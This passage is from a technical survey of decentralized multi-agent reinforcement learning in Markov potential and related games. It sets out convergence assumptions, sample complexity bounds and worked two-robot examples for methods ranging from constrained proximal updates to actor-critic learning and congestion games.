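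Alatur, Ramponi, He and Krause proved in 2023 that pricing can fail in this way, and used turns instead. In their method, each player in turn solves a constrained single-agent problem while the others wait. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, removed the turns. Written for rewards that players want to maximise, their update looks for the profile π that maximises

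Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to V_c(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + margin ≤ limit,

where πₜ is the current profile. This is a proximal update, meaning that it penalises distance from the current point. With a small enough η, the penalty outweighs the curvature of Φ and V_c. The problem then has a single solution, which gradient steps can find. The penalty in the constraint also keeps each new profile inside the limit.

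The players don't know Φ, but they can carry out the update separately. They take a series of small steps and estimate the total cost before each one. If the cost is acceptable, each player follows the gradient of its own reward; otherwise, each moves in the direction that lowers the cost. Either way, each player also moves back slightly towards its own part of πₜ, which it can do without knowing the others' policies. All players observe the same cost, so they agree on which step to take.

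With exact gradients, the method needs about 1/ε² updates of about 1/ε² small steps each, or about 1/ε⁴ steps in total. With sampled play, each update takes about 1/ε³ small steps because exploration makes the gradients noisy, and each step takes about 1/ε² runs to estimate the cost, for a total of about 1/ε⁷ runs.

| | With turns | Without turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1/ε³ (Song and colleagues) | 1/ε⁵ (Ding and colleagues) |
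| Joint limit | 1/ε⁵ (Alatur, Ramponi, He and Krause) | 1/ε⁷ (Jordan and colleagues) |

In both rows, the bound without turn-taking is larger by a factor of 1/ε², which is 100 at ε = 0.1. All four entries are upper bounds, so better proofs or algorithms might shrink the difference.

The remaining assumptions are substantial. D must be finite. The players must start from a profile strictly inside the limit, which in general may be as hard to find as the global minimum of their shared cost. From any such profile, the penalised problem must also have a solution that satisfies its constraint by a fixed margin. At the end of each update, the players adopt the policies from a randomly chosen small step. The proof requires them all to choose the same step, so they still need a shared random number, although they no longer take turns. The theorem then guarantees, in expectation, that some profile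 produced along the way is a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium.

The full pseudocode for the sampled version computes gradients by multiplying the average reward of a batch by the average score. In expectation, this divides the useful part of the gradient by the number of runs, so a batch of 100 runs leaves only 1% of it. Multiplying reward and score within each run before averaging avoids the problem.

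Jordan and colleagues tested the method on an energy market and on a pollution game with two, four or eight factories. A factory earns more from dirty production, but a single dirty factory triggers a tax on all of them. The joint limit sets a minimum level of total production. The factories settled at a constrained equilibrium that approximately met this minimum.

### Players who cannot see the state

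Messages seem harder to avoid when each player receives only a noisy observation of the state. A player's best action may then depend on everything it has observed and done so far. Robot 1's belief about a shared door should also depend on what robot 2 has done and seen. The usual remedy is for the players to share information, so that they can plan almost like a single decision-maker. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) report in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* that one such method for cooperative games runs in quasi-polynomial time, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of players.

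Jordan and Kamgarpour do without messages in games where each player has a separate state that depends only on its own actions. An example is several transmitters, each with its own battery, competing for one radio channel. The players affect one another's rewards, but not one another's states or observations. Transmitter 1 would therefore learn nothing about its own battery from transmitter 2's observations. The rewards must also have a potential at every step.

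The second condition is that old observations lose their influence. Suppose a player updates two different beliefs about its state using the same action and the same observation. Each update must shrink the difference between the beliefs to at most 1 − ρ times its previous size. With ρ = 0.5, less than 0.1% of the difference remains after ten steps. This condition, called filter stability, requires states that mix well and observations that are noisy enough.

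A player can then base its policy on a window containing its last m observations and the actions between them. Jordan and Kamgarpour treat each window as a state of a new, fully observed game. The values in the two games differ by at most

4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1).

For H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 21 observations reduces this error to about 0.04. An exact equilibrium of the window game is then a 0.08-Nash equilibrium of the original game, even against a player that remembers its whole history. With two observations and two actions, there are about 2.2 trillion such windows, compared with about 8 × 10⁵⁹ full histories at the last step.

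With the history cut off, the window game has only an approximate potential. It is a Markov α-potential game, where α is twice the error above.

To learn in this game, all players hold their policies fixed for a batch of episodes. Each player uses its own data to estimate the transition probabilities between its windows and the average rewards of its actions. It then computes action values backwards from the last step and, for each window, moves a small fraction of its probability to the best action. This resembles the Frank–Wolfe step of Dong and colleagues, but it isn't model-free because the players estimate transition probabilities.

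The number of samples is quasi-polynomial, of order

(κ·n·H·A·Z / (pmin·ε)) raised to a power of order (1/ρ)·log(A/(pmin·ε)).

Z is the largest number of possible observations for any player, and pmin is the smallest probability of any observation in any state. κ measures how much more often a best response would encounter some window than the learners' policies do. The number of players n appears only in the base, so for fixed accuracy the complexity grows polynomially with n.

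The required batch length is still enormous, because the players must see even rare windows often enough to learn from them. With two actions, pmin = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and m = 10, it contains a factor of about 10³⁸. The theorem also assumes that κ stays moderate during learning, and it is an open question which games satisfy this.

The players send no messages, but they agree beforehand to run the same algorithm. They need the same window length, step sizes and batch length, and the formulas for these include the number of players. With high probability, at least one profile reached during learning is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but the players don't find out which.

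### Exchanging policy parameters with neighbours

Turns or shared information help the players converge in all these games. Later methods converge without them but have drawbacks. Messages can also help players reach a better equilibrium. The two robots can converge to (R, R) without messages, but a message could help them reach (L, L) instead.

*Policy Gradient Play with Networked Agents in Markov Potential Games* (Aydın and Eksin, 2023) studies players who exchange policy parameters over a network. Each player's policy depends on the state, its own parameters and everyone else's. A player communicates only with its neighbours, so it keeps estimates of every other player's parameters and repeatedly averages them with its neighbours' estimates.

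Suppose messages travel around a ring from robot 1 to robot 2 to robot 3 and back. Robot 1 has a parameter equal to 8, which the other two initially estimate as 0. At each exchange, they both average their own estimate with the one they receive. After three exchanges, robot 2's estimate is 7 and robot 3's is 4, although robot 3 never receives a message directly from robot 1. In practice, robot 1's parameter changes during learning, but the changes shrink over time, so the estimates can catch up.

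Besides exchanging messages, all players must stop each run after the same random number of steps, which they can arrange with a common random seed. They must also observe the joint action at one sampled moment, because a player's parameters influence everyone's behaviour and that player's gradient includes all the players' scores.

The 2023 theorem requires correct initial estimates and proves convergence in expectation. *Almost Sure Convergence of Networked Policy Gradient over Time-Varying Networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2024) allows incorrect initial estimates and links that come and go, and proves that the slope of the potential goes to zero with probability one. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the expected squared slope falls to ε after about 1/ε² updates, so reducing the slope itself to ε takes about 1/ε⁴. The probability-one result excludes these step sizes, which give the fastest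 rate.

As with softmax policies, a zero gradient does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Aydın and Eksin's theorem does not bound the Nash gap, although they call the limit an approximate equilibrium.

The networked policies also require a stronger potential condition than usual. Changing player i's parameters changes how the others behave, so the private term in player i's value no longer automatically drops out of its gradient. Aydın and Eksin therefore assume that each player's gradient matches that of a common potential. This assumption holds when all players receive identical rewards.

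In the main experiment, five vendors with identical rewards chose when to supply a product. Over 100 runs, vendors with networked policies earned more than independent ones and converged about as fast. The network's shape made little difference to the final result. However, the networked policies also used the other vendors' stock, while the independent policies used only a vendor's own, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from exchanging parameters.

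### One bit for choosing an equilibrium

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, use messages to choose among equilibria. Their method divides play into long phases. At the start of each phase, every player draws one of its deterministic policies uniformly at random, then follows it throughout the phase apart from occasional random actions. Each player uses the states and its own rewards to estimate the policy's value Uᵢ and the value of its best response to the other players.

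The player then sends one bit to everyone else, meaning either "content" or "discontent". If it could gain more than a chosen tolerance by changing policy alone, it always signals discontent. Otherwise, it signals content with probability

q^( wᵢ·(Cᵢ − gᵢ(Uᵢ)) ),

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that all players share. The weight wᵢ and the increasing function gᵢ determine how player i's value counts towards social welfare, which is the sum of wᵢ·gᵢ(Uᵢ) over players. Cᵢ is an upper bound on gᵢ(Uᵢ). With gᵢ(U) = U and equal weights, welfare is the sum of the players' values. With logarithms, maximising welfare means maximising the product of the values, which favours balanced outcomes.

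The players draw their bits independently, so the probability that all of them are content is the product of the individual probabilities. Multiplying powers of q adds their exponents, which gives

q^(C − welfare), where C = Σ wᵢCᵢ,

for any profile in which every player is within its tolerance. The players never add up their rewards, yet the probability of joint content depends on the total.

For the two robots, let q = 0.01, wᵢ = Cᵢ = 1 and gᵢ(U) = U, with a very small tolerance and exact estimates:

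| Profile | Reward for each robot | Probability that one robot is content | Probability that both are content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (L, L) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (R, R) | 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.025 |
| (L, R) or (R, L) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robots try all four profiles equally often, and about 97.5% of the phases in which both are content come from (L, L). Each robot counts how often it used L and how often it used R in those phases. After the exploration phases, it commits to the action with the higher count, which leads both robots to L wherever they started.

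The one-bit rule favors the joint action with higher welfare even when another has higher potential. In the earlier variant where each robot receives a bonus of 0.5 whenever the other chooses R, (R, R) gives each robot 1.1 and (L, L) gives each 1, but gradient learners reach (L, L) from most random starts. Under the one-bit rule with Cᵢ = 1.1, (R, R) accounts for about 72% of the phases in which both robots are content, so they eventually commit to R.

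The bound Cᵢ should be close to the highest value a player can get. In the original game with Cᵢ = 2, the robots would both be content only once in 10,000 tries of (L, L).

### What the regret bound requires

Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret in welfare, unlike the Nash regret used earlier. They add up, over T steps, how far the group falls short of the best equilibrium within the players' tolerances. With exploration phases proportional in number to log T, the expected regret is at most

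C₁ + C₂·log T + C₃·ξ·T,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants and ξ is the exploration rate within a phase. The last term is the cost of choosing an equilibrium while the other players are still exploring. For two players with rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, C₃ is 800 when welfare is the sum of values. An exploration rate of 0.001 then allows a loss of 0.8 per step, measured against a welfare of at most 20.

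A second version mixes exploration with exploitation. Before each phase, every player sends an extra bit meaning "explore" or "exploit", and all players explore if any of them sends "explore". The regret bound has the same form as the first version's.

Both versions assume that one equilibrium is strictly better than all the others. Each player counts only its own policies, so if several equilibria tie for best, players may choose policies from different ones. Even without a tie, a player's policy could belong to several weaker equilibria and so be counted more often than its policy in the best one. The theorem rules this out by requiring q to be small enough, which means below about 0.42 for the robots.

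A player who uses a smaller q than the others gets more weight in the group's choice, so the rule relies on players not choosing a smaller q to gain weight.

The method does not require a potential function, so it also applies to general Markov games. But it searches only deterministic policies, and some games have no deterministic equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player can always gain 2 by switching, so if the tolerance is below 2, no pair of deterministic policies satisfies both players.

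The search is also slow. A player with A actions in each of S states has A^S deterministic policies, and the players have to search all combinations of their policies. Three players with three actions and three states have 27 policies each, or 19,683 joint policies. With ten states, they have about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies and would need that many phases on average to try the best one once. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a player needs to store counts only for policies it has tried, which saves memory but doesn't shorten the search. C₂ grows at least as fast as the square of the number of joint policies, so adding a fourth player with 27 policies multiplies it by at least 729. A short message in each phase is therefore consistent with Hart and Mansour's exponential communication bounds, because the number of phases can itself grow exponentially.

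In simulations of a game with 19,683 joint policies, the welfare of the most frequently endorsed policies, averaged over 50 runs, rose towards that of the best equilibrium. The explore-then-commit version used a million exploration phases of 250 steps each, although the game had only 81 combinations of state and joint action. If the players had shared their actions and rewards, they could have estimated the whole game directly and then computed its best equilibrium.

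## Learning from own payoffs in one unbroken run

The methods described so far can learn Nash equilibria of potential games from sampled play, but they need restarts, periods in which no player changes policy, or both. A warehouse that runs day and night allows neither. Researchers first removed the need for restarts and later the need for fixed policies, but each step made the guaranteed convergence slower or the guarantee weaker.

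### One run divided into phases

Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, let play continue without restarts but divide it into long exploration phases. During a phase, each player keeps one deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions, and uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each of its own actions. When the phase ends, a player keeps its policy if it is close to a best reply. Otherwise, the player keeps it with a fixed probability and switches to a best reply the rest of the time.

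Staying put some of the time prevents the two robots from swapping sides forever. Suppose they start at (L, R) and each switches with probability 0.5 in each phase. Exactly one of them switches half the time, so they reach (L, L) or (R, R) after two phases on average.

The method works in weakly acyclic games, where players can get from any deterministic profile to an equilibrium through some sequence of switches, with one player at a time switching to a best reply. Markov potential games are weakly acyclic because each such switch raises Φ. Matching pennies is not, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) criticise the restriction to pure strategies for this reason in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*. Maheshwari and colleagues object that the method requires coordination. All players must start and end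 each phase together, as with the frozen batches of Zhang, Ren and Li.

### Fast value estimates and slow policies

Maheshwari and colleagues removed the phases. Their players update after every step, and each keeps a policy πᵢ and a table qᵢ of estimated action values. Suppose player i takes action aᵢ in state s, receives reward rᵢ and then sees the next state s′. It proceeds as follows:

1. It moves one entry of its table toward the new evidence: qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + κ·[ rᵢ + γ·Σ πᵢ(b | s′)·qᵢ(s′, b) − qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ], with the sum over its own actions b.
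2. It moves its policy in state s a fraction β of the way toward the action with the highest estimate there. With β = 0.01, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.505, 0.495) if L looks better.
3. In s′ it picks a uniformly random action with probability θᵢ, and otherwise follows πᵢ.

All other entries stay unchanged. This is an actor-critic method, in which a critic (the table) evaluates the actions of an actor (the policy). It is model-free and uses no gradient.

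Both step sizes shrink, but β, which controls the policy updates, shrinks faster than κ, which controls the value updates. For example, κ could be n^(−0.6), where n counts how often the player has taken that action in that state, and β could be n^(−0.9), where n counts visits to the state. At n = 100, κ is 0.063 and β is 0.016. At n = 10,000, they are 0.004 and 0.00025, so the ratio of κ to β grows from about 4 to about 16. Eventually the policies change so slowly, compared with the value estimates, that each player's critic is learning in an almost stationary problem. This replaces the frozen phases, so the players don't need a common clock.

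The proof treats the two speeds separately. If the policies stood still, step 1 would shrink the errors in qᵢ on average, because the future enters with a weight of γ < 1, and the estimates would converge to the true action values. The slow policies then approximately follow a continuous path along which every player moves toward its best action in every state. Along this path, Φ rises at a rate of at least

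(c(1 − γ)/D)·(sum over players of what each could gain by best-responding),

where c is the lowest relative speed at which the policy in any state changes. Φ therefore keeps rising until no player can gain. Here the starting distribution in D is only a set of weights in the proof, so nobody has to place the robots anywhere.

The theorem relies on exploration to ensure visits to every state, and it also requires some joint action that, if repeated forever, would keep leading play through every state without a fixed period. It then states that, with probability one, the value estimates become exact and the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The policies may still drift within that set if it contains a continuum of equilibria.

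### What exploration does to the limit

The 2023 version of this proof has a gap. It treats the other players' actions as draws from their policies π₋ᵢ, but the actions that determine player i's rewards include the random ones from step 3. Player i therefore learns the values of its actions against opponents who explore, and θ stays fixed for the whole run.

The error can change the outcome. Suppose the two robots share these rewards:

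| | Robot 2 plays L | Robot 2 plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 plays L | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 1 plays R | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Robot 2 does better with L whatever robot 1 does, so (L, L) is the only equilibrium. But with θ = 0.2, robot 2 still plays R 10% of the time after it has learned L. Robot 1 then averages 0.9 from L and 0.945 from R, so it learns R. The policies settle at (R, L), where robot 1 could gain 0.05 by switching to L. If θ were below about 0.105, they would settle at (L, L). In general, fixed exploration supports a claim about approximate equilibria, with an error that depends on θ.

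The theorem also gives no convergence rate, which Maheshwari and colleagues leave to future work. Its assumptions are too weak to imply a useful one. If ten players with two actions each explore with θ = 0.1, the joint action that keeps play moving through all the states may have a probability of only 0.05¹⁰ per step, or about one in ten trillion. The players would still visit every state infinitely often, which is all an asymptotic theorem requires.

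The players must also agree beforehand, though only on how quickly their step sizes shrink. Each can choose its own θ and multiply its step sizes by its own constants, but every player's policy must become slow relative to every other player's value estimates. Suppose robot 1 uses step-size exponents of 0.5 for its value estimates and 0.6 for its policy, while robot 2 uses 0.8 and 0.9. Each robot's policy changes more slowly than its own value estimates, but robot 1's policy changes faster than robot 2's value estimates can follow.

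### A second critic

In potential games, a slow policy and a fast critic are enough because Φ keeps the policies on course. Zero-sum games have no such function. Donmez and colleagues add a second critic and prove convergence for two-player zero-sum games and for games with any number of players who share one reward. Each player keeps action values q, a policy π and state values v, and updates them at three speeds:

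- The fast critic moves q(s, a) toward r + γ·v(s′) for the state and action that just occurred. It divides the step by π(a | s), so an action that the player takes 5% of the time moves 20 times as far when it does occur, and all actions learn at the same average rate.
- The actor moves π in every state toward the action with the highest q, mixed with a share ε of uniformly random play.
- The slow critic moves v(s) toward the average of q(s, ·) under π.

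While v barely changes, each state resembles a one-shot game in which the payoff is the current reward plus a fixed value for the next state. The actor has time to settle in these games before v changes much.

In matching pennies, players who take very small steps toward their best responses spiral inward, whereas players who follow gradients spiral outward. The amounts the two players could gain by best-responding add up to |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|. As both move toward their best responses, their effects on each other cancel out in this sum, so it falls at a rate proportional to its size.

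Games with a shared reward are harder to handle with a slow critic. A zero-sum state has one equilibrium value, but a state where the two robots play their coordination game can be worth 1 or 0.6, depending on which equilibrium they settle on, so the usual argument that repeated value updates shrink all errors may fail. Donmez and colleagues instead use an argument based on quasi-monotonicity, extending earlier work on such games.

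They build exploration into their guarantee by defining an effective game in which choosing an action means playing it with probability 1 − ε + ε/A and each other action with probability ε/A, where A is the number of actions. The players learn an equilibrium of that game, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game with an error proportional to ε. For the two robots at (L, L), reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the gap from the earlier 0.046 to 0.005.

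Ding and colleagues had found a rule that works in both cooperative and competitive games, but it required exact values. With the new method, each player needs only the state and its own rewards, although all players use the same ε and the same three step-size schedules. The method has no guarantee for potential games in which the players' rewards differ, the case that Maheshwari and colleagues' theorem was meant to cover.

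### Games that almost have a potential

Guo and colleagues introduced Markov α-potential games. In these games, when one player switches policy, the changes in that player's value and in Φ differ by at most α. Every game belongs to this class if α is large enough, so the definition is informative only when α is small. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1, switching policy changes a player's value by at most 1/(1 − γ), so a constant Φ works with α = 1/(1 − γ).

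The −27 loop in the coordination game gives a lower bound on α. The changes in Φ around the loop add up to zero, so at least one of the four switches must have a discrepancy of 27/4 = 6.75 or more. After rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, α is at least 0.675, compared with a trivial value of 10.

Guo and colleagues bounded Nash regret for two methods that both use an oracle for exact action values. In one, all players take projected gradient steps at the same time. In the other, the players with the largest possible improvements move in turn. Etesami calculates how small α must be for these bounds to limit the gap to less than 1/(1 − γ). For two players with two actions each, a mismatch coefficient of 2 and γ = 0.9, the less restrictive bound requires α below about 0.0000016, ignoring constants.

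### One cost sample per step

Etesami's September 2026 paper replaces the exact oracle with samples and proves bounds on the average Nash gap that hold with high probability. Its players see the state, their own actions and their own realised costs, which lie between 0 and 1 and which they want to keep low. Each player estimates how much worse than average each of its actions is:

estimate(a) = g·( 1/π(a | s) − 1 ) for the action it took, and −g for every other action.

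Here g is a single number the player receives at that step, such as its cost. If a player whose policy gives L probability 0.25 takes L and receives g = 0.4, the estimate is 1.2 for L and −0.4 for R. Because costs are never negative, an action always looks bad when the player has just taken it. Over many steps, though, the average estimate for L approaches the average g after L minus the average g under the whole policy.

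The player then applies the natural policy gradient update, but never lets a probability fall below a floor:

π(a | s) ← max{ ζ/A, λ·π(a | s)·exp(−η·r(a)/(1 − γ)) }.

In this update, r(a) is an averaged estimate, η is the step size, ζ is the exploration rate, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the multiplication would take (0.9, 0.1) to (0.97, 0.03) and the floor is 0.05, the new policy is (0.95, 0.05). This is also the policy closest to the old one in Kullback–Leibler divergence after accounting for the estimated costs, so Etesami calls the update KL-projected. The floor prevents the failure described earlier, in which a robot that used the natural update with noisy estimates sometimes stopped trying its better action.

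In the first version, all players keep their policies fixed until every state has come up about A/η times. Since everyone sees the same states, they can all count the visits and know without a message when to update. In the online version, nobody waits. After each step, a player updates a running estimate for the state that just occurred,

r ← (1 − ω)·r + ω·(new estimate),

limits its size, and immediately changes its policy in that state. For a run of 30 million steps, ignoring constants, the theorem sets η to about 0.00003, ω to 0.001 and ζ to 0.1. The running estimate then reflects roughly the last thousand visits to a state.

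The updates are asynchronous because different states update at different times, though all players update together in the current state. A state's stored estimate may be out of date when play returns there, because policies in other states have changed. To limit this delay, Etesami assumes coverage, meaning that as long as all players keep exploring, play starting from any state reaches any other given state within H steps with probability at least p. The proof compares the actual run with an imaginary one in which the policies are frozen for H steps. The updates are so small that the two runs rarely differ, so coverage carries over to the actual run.

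With frozen policies, the part of the bound that shrinks is of order T^(−1/4) after T updates. The waiting time between updates also grows with T, so in terms of N steps of play the rate is N^(−1/6). The online bound shrinks as N^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, logarithms and the terms that do not shrink, this gives:

| Average gap | Updates, frozen policies | Steps, frozen policies | Steps, online |
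| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |

Without frozen policies, the bound is thus about 30 times larger at a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 times larger at 0.01. Both theorems bound an average over the run, so the final policies may still be far from equilibrium.

The players again depend on a common schedule. The formulas for η, ω and ζ contain H, p, the length of the run, the number of players and several properties of the game.

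### The terms that do not shrink

Three sources of error remain however long the players learn. The first is α. The second is the bias b, the largest difference between the estimator's average and the true advantage. The third is the influence δ_P, the most that one player's choice of action can change the probability distribution of the next state. It enters through

L = γδ_P/(1 − γ).

| Source of error | Frozen policies | Online |
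| --- | --- | --- |
| Imperfect potential | α^(1/6) | α^(2/15) |
| Biased estimates | b^(2/3) | b^(2/3) |
| Influence on transitions | L(1 + L)/(1 − γ) | L(1 + L)/(1 − γ) |

The first two rows omit factors that depend on the size of the game. Even without those factors, a small α adds a lot to the bounds because the exponents are small. An α of one in a million contributes 0.1 to the first bound and 0.16 to the second. For two players with two actions and little influence on transitions, the frozen-policy bound is informative only if α is below about 0.03, though the bounds of Guo and colleagues require a far smaller α. The online bound requires an α below about 0.000002, even before accounting for coverage.

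The T^(−1/4) rate in the frozen-policy theorem also depends on these errors. The theorem holds the exploration rate ζ constant, at a level set by α and b, so the T^(−1/4) rate describes how quickly the players approach a fixed level of error. As α and b go to zero, that level falls, but the constant in front of T^(−1/4) grows without limit. For an exact potential game with unbiased estimates, ζ must shrink with T. Etesami gives a schedule for this case with a rate of T^(−1/6), or N^(−1/9) in steps of play. Reaching a gap of 0.1 then takes about 10⁹ steps, more than the online bound requires.

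As the third row shows, even in an exact potential game with α and b both zero, the bound keeps an error floor whenever players influence the transitions. At γ = 0.9, no gap can exceed 10. The influence term is about 0.09 for δ_P = 0.001, about 1 for δ_P = 0.01 and about 17 for δ_P = 0.1. The last value is above the maximum gap, so the bound is uninformative there. In the GoodState game, one player's action can change the probability of the good state by 0.8, so the term would be about 590 at the same γ.

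### What replaced the mismatch coefficient

This floor is the price of removing D. The earlier proofs bounded d*, the visits after a player switches to a best response, by a multiple of the current visits d. The multiple may be huge, but it multiplies something that goes to zero. Etesami instead writes d* as d plus a difference. One player's switch can change the distribution of visits by at most L, which gives

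best possible gain ≤ (1/(1 − γ))·[ Σ d(s)·improvement(s) + 2L(1 + L) ].

The sum shrinks as the players learn, and the last term does not.

Removing D therefore helps most when players barely affect the state. When they don't affect it at all, d* equals d, and both the multiple and the added term are harmless.

The floor may be avoidable when the estimates are good. Coverage implies that d(s) is at least (1 − γ)γ^H·p in every state, which also limits the ratio of d* to d in the older argument. With γ = 0.9, H = 5 and p = 0.5, d* is at most 34 times d. Using that factor in the last step of the proof would remove the influence term but make the constant larger.

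The online bound also still depends on the number of states, S. S appears explicitly only inside a logarithm, but the bound is also proportional to √(H/p). Play can visit at most H different states in H steps, and each of the S states must come up with probability at least p, so H/p is at least S. The bound on the gap therefore grows at least as fast as √S, and the number of steps needed for a given gap grows at least as fast as S^3.75. For 100 states, S^3.75 is about 30 million.

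The general theorems assume that players receive a number g that makes the bias small, but do not show how to obtain it. If g is the realised cost, the estimates measure only an action's immediate cost, not its effect on future costs, and the bias can be as large as L.

Learning only from immediate costs can lead learners badly astray, even in an exact potential game. The simplest case is a single robot. An empty battery costs 0.9 per step and recharging costs 0.1. At the next step, the battery is empty with probability 0.1 if the robot recharged and 0.9 if it did not. With γ = 0.9, recharging reduces the expected discounted cost at the next step by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, well above the 0.1 it costs. A robot that learns only from immediate costs estimates that recharging is worse by 0.1, so it recharges only as often as the exploration floor requires. Never recharging has a total discounted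 cost about 5.5 higher than always recharging. Further play would not correct this error, because the estimates don't include anything about the next step.

### Congestion games

Etesami proves that realised costs are enough for one class of games, provided each player has little influence. In these games, n players choose among shared resources, as when users send jobs to machines. The cost of a machine depends on its current condition and how many users it has. Its next condition depends on the same two things, independently of the other machines.

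While the machines' conditions stay fixed, such a game has an exact potential, which Robert Rosenthal discovered. The potential adds up each machine's per-user cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. If each user's cost is 0.1 times the number of users on the machine, a machine with three users contributes 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. When one of them leaves, the potential falls by 0.3, which was that user's cost. If that user then joins a machine that already has one user, the potential rises by 0.2, which is the user's new cost.

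The match becomes inexact when machines change condition, because a user's choice affects their future. Let δ be the largest change that one additional user can make to the distribution of a machine's next condition. If each player uses at most q machines at a time, then

α = 4nqγδ/(1 − γ)², b = 4nqγδ/(1 − γ) and δ_P ≤ 2qδ.

All three go to zero as δ does, and none depends on the number of states. The potential is also a discounted sum of a per-step function, which allows a sharper theorem in which α itself is added to the bound. For α = 0.001, the added term is then 0.001, whereas α^(2/15) is about 0.4.

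An earlier algorithm by Cui and colleagues for these games used restarts and needed a central computer to solve a large one-shot game before every update. The new algorithm learns from each user's own realised delays. As δ goes to zero, the average gap shrinks at a rate of T^(−2/15), with no constant error remaining.

With ten users who each choose one of two machines and γ = 0.9, the bias term alone falls below 0.1 only when δ is under about one in a million, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage. Etesami expects δ to be small in large systems, where one more user has little effect. The bound contains n times δ, however, so adding users reduces the error only if δ shrinks faster than 1/n. If a machine's condition depends on the fraction of users who choose it, δ is proportional to 1/n, and adding users does not reduce the error.

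Coverage is also hard to achieve with many machines. Twenty machines with three conditions each have about 3.5 billion joint states, and play must keep returning to each. The factor √(H/p) is then at least 59,000.

### Independent states without a potential

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026), from the following month, does not require a potential or a common state. It studies games in which each player's state depends only on that player's own actions, as in Jordan and Kamgarpour's transmitter example. Rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions, but each player sees only its own state and reward. The objective is the long-run average reward per step.

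Each player has a long-run frequency for each state and action, which is how often it is in that state and takes that action. Because the players are independent, the frequency of any joint combination is the product of their separate frequencies. If the others' policies are fixed, a player's average reward is therefore linear in its own frequencies, so the players are in effect playing a one-shot game in which each chooses a list of frequencies.

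Not every list is possible, because a player must enter each state as often as it leaves it. How often it enters a state depends on transition probabilities it doesn't know, so each player estimates these from its own experience and keeps a range of plausible values. It revises the range only when its count for some state and action has doubled, which happens about 20 times in a million trials. After every step, it updates its frequencies by mirror descent, using a single reward. So the method is independent and needs no frozen policies or signals, but it isn't model-free.

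The assumptions concern each player's own state. Whatever policy a player uses, the effect of its starting state must fade at a guaranteed rate, and the player must be able to visit all its own states in a finite time. With ten players and five states each, every player has to visit only its own five, whereas the method for α-potential games would require visits to all 9.8 million joint states.

The rate is also much faster. After an initial period of coverage, each player's average regret against its best fixed policy falls as T^(−1/2) with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 100 steps and reaching 0.01 takes about 10,000, compared with 3 × 10⁷ and 10¹⁵ steps to bring the online Nash gap in α-potential games to the same values.

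These numbers measure different things, though. Low regret only makes the record of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, as in the general games of Yorulmaz and colleagues. The policies in use at any moment may still be far from a Nash equilibrium, which a bound on the Nash gap would rule out for most of the run. A Nash guarantee for arbitrary rewards is unlikely at such speeds, because a game in which every player has only one state is an ordinary one-shot game, and finding a Nash equilibrium in one-shot games is PPAD-hard.

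Etesami shows that the policies in use converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability as close to one as desired, if step sizes shrink over time and the game meets an extra condition called global variational stability. Roughly, this condition requires the players' combined gradient directions to lead toward the same equilibrium from any profile. This last-iterate result is asymptotic and has no rate. The two robots' game does not meet the condition, because their gradients lead to (L, L) from some starting points and to (R, R) from others.
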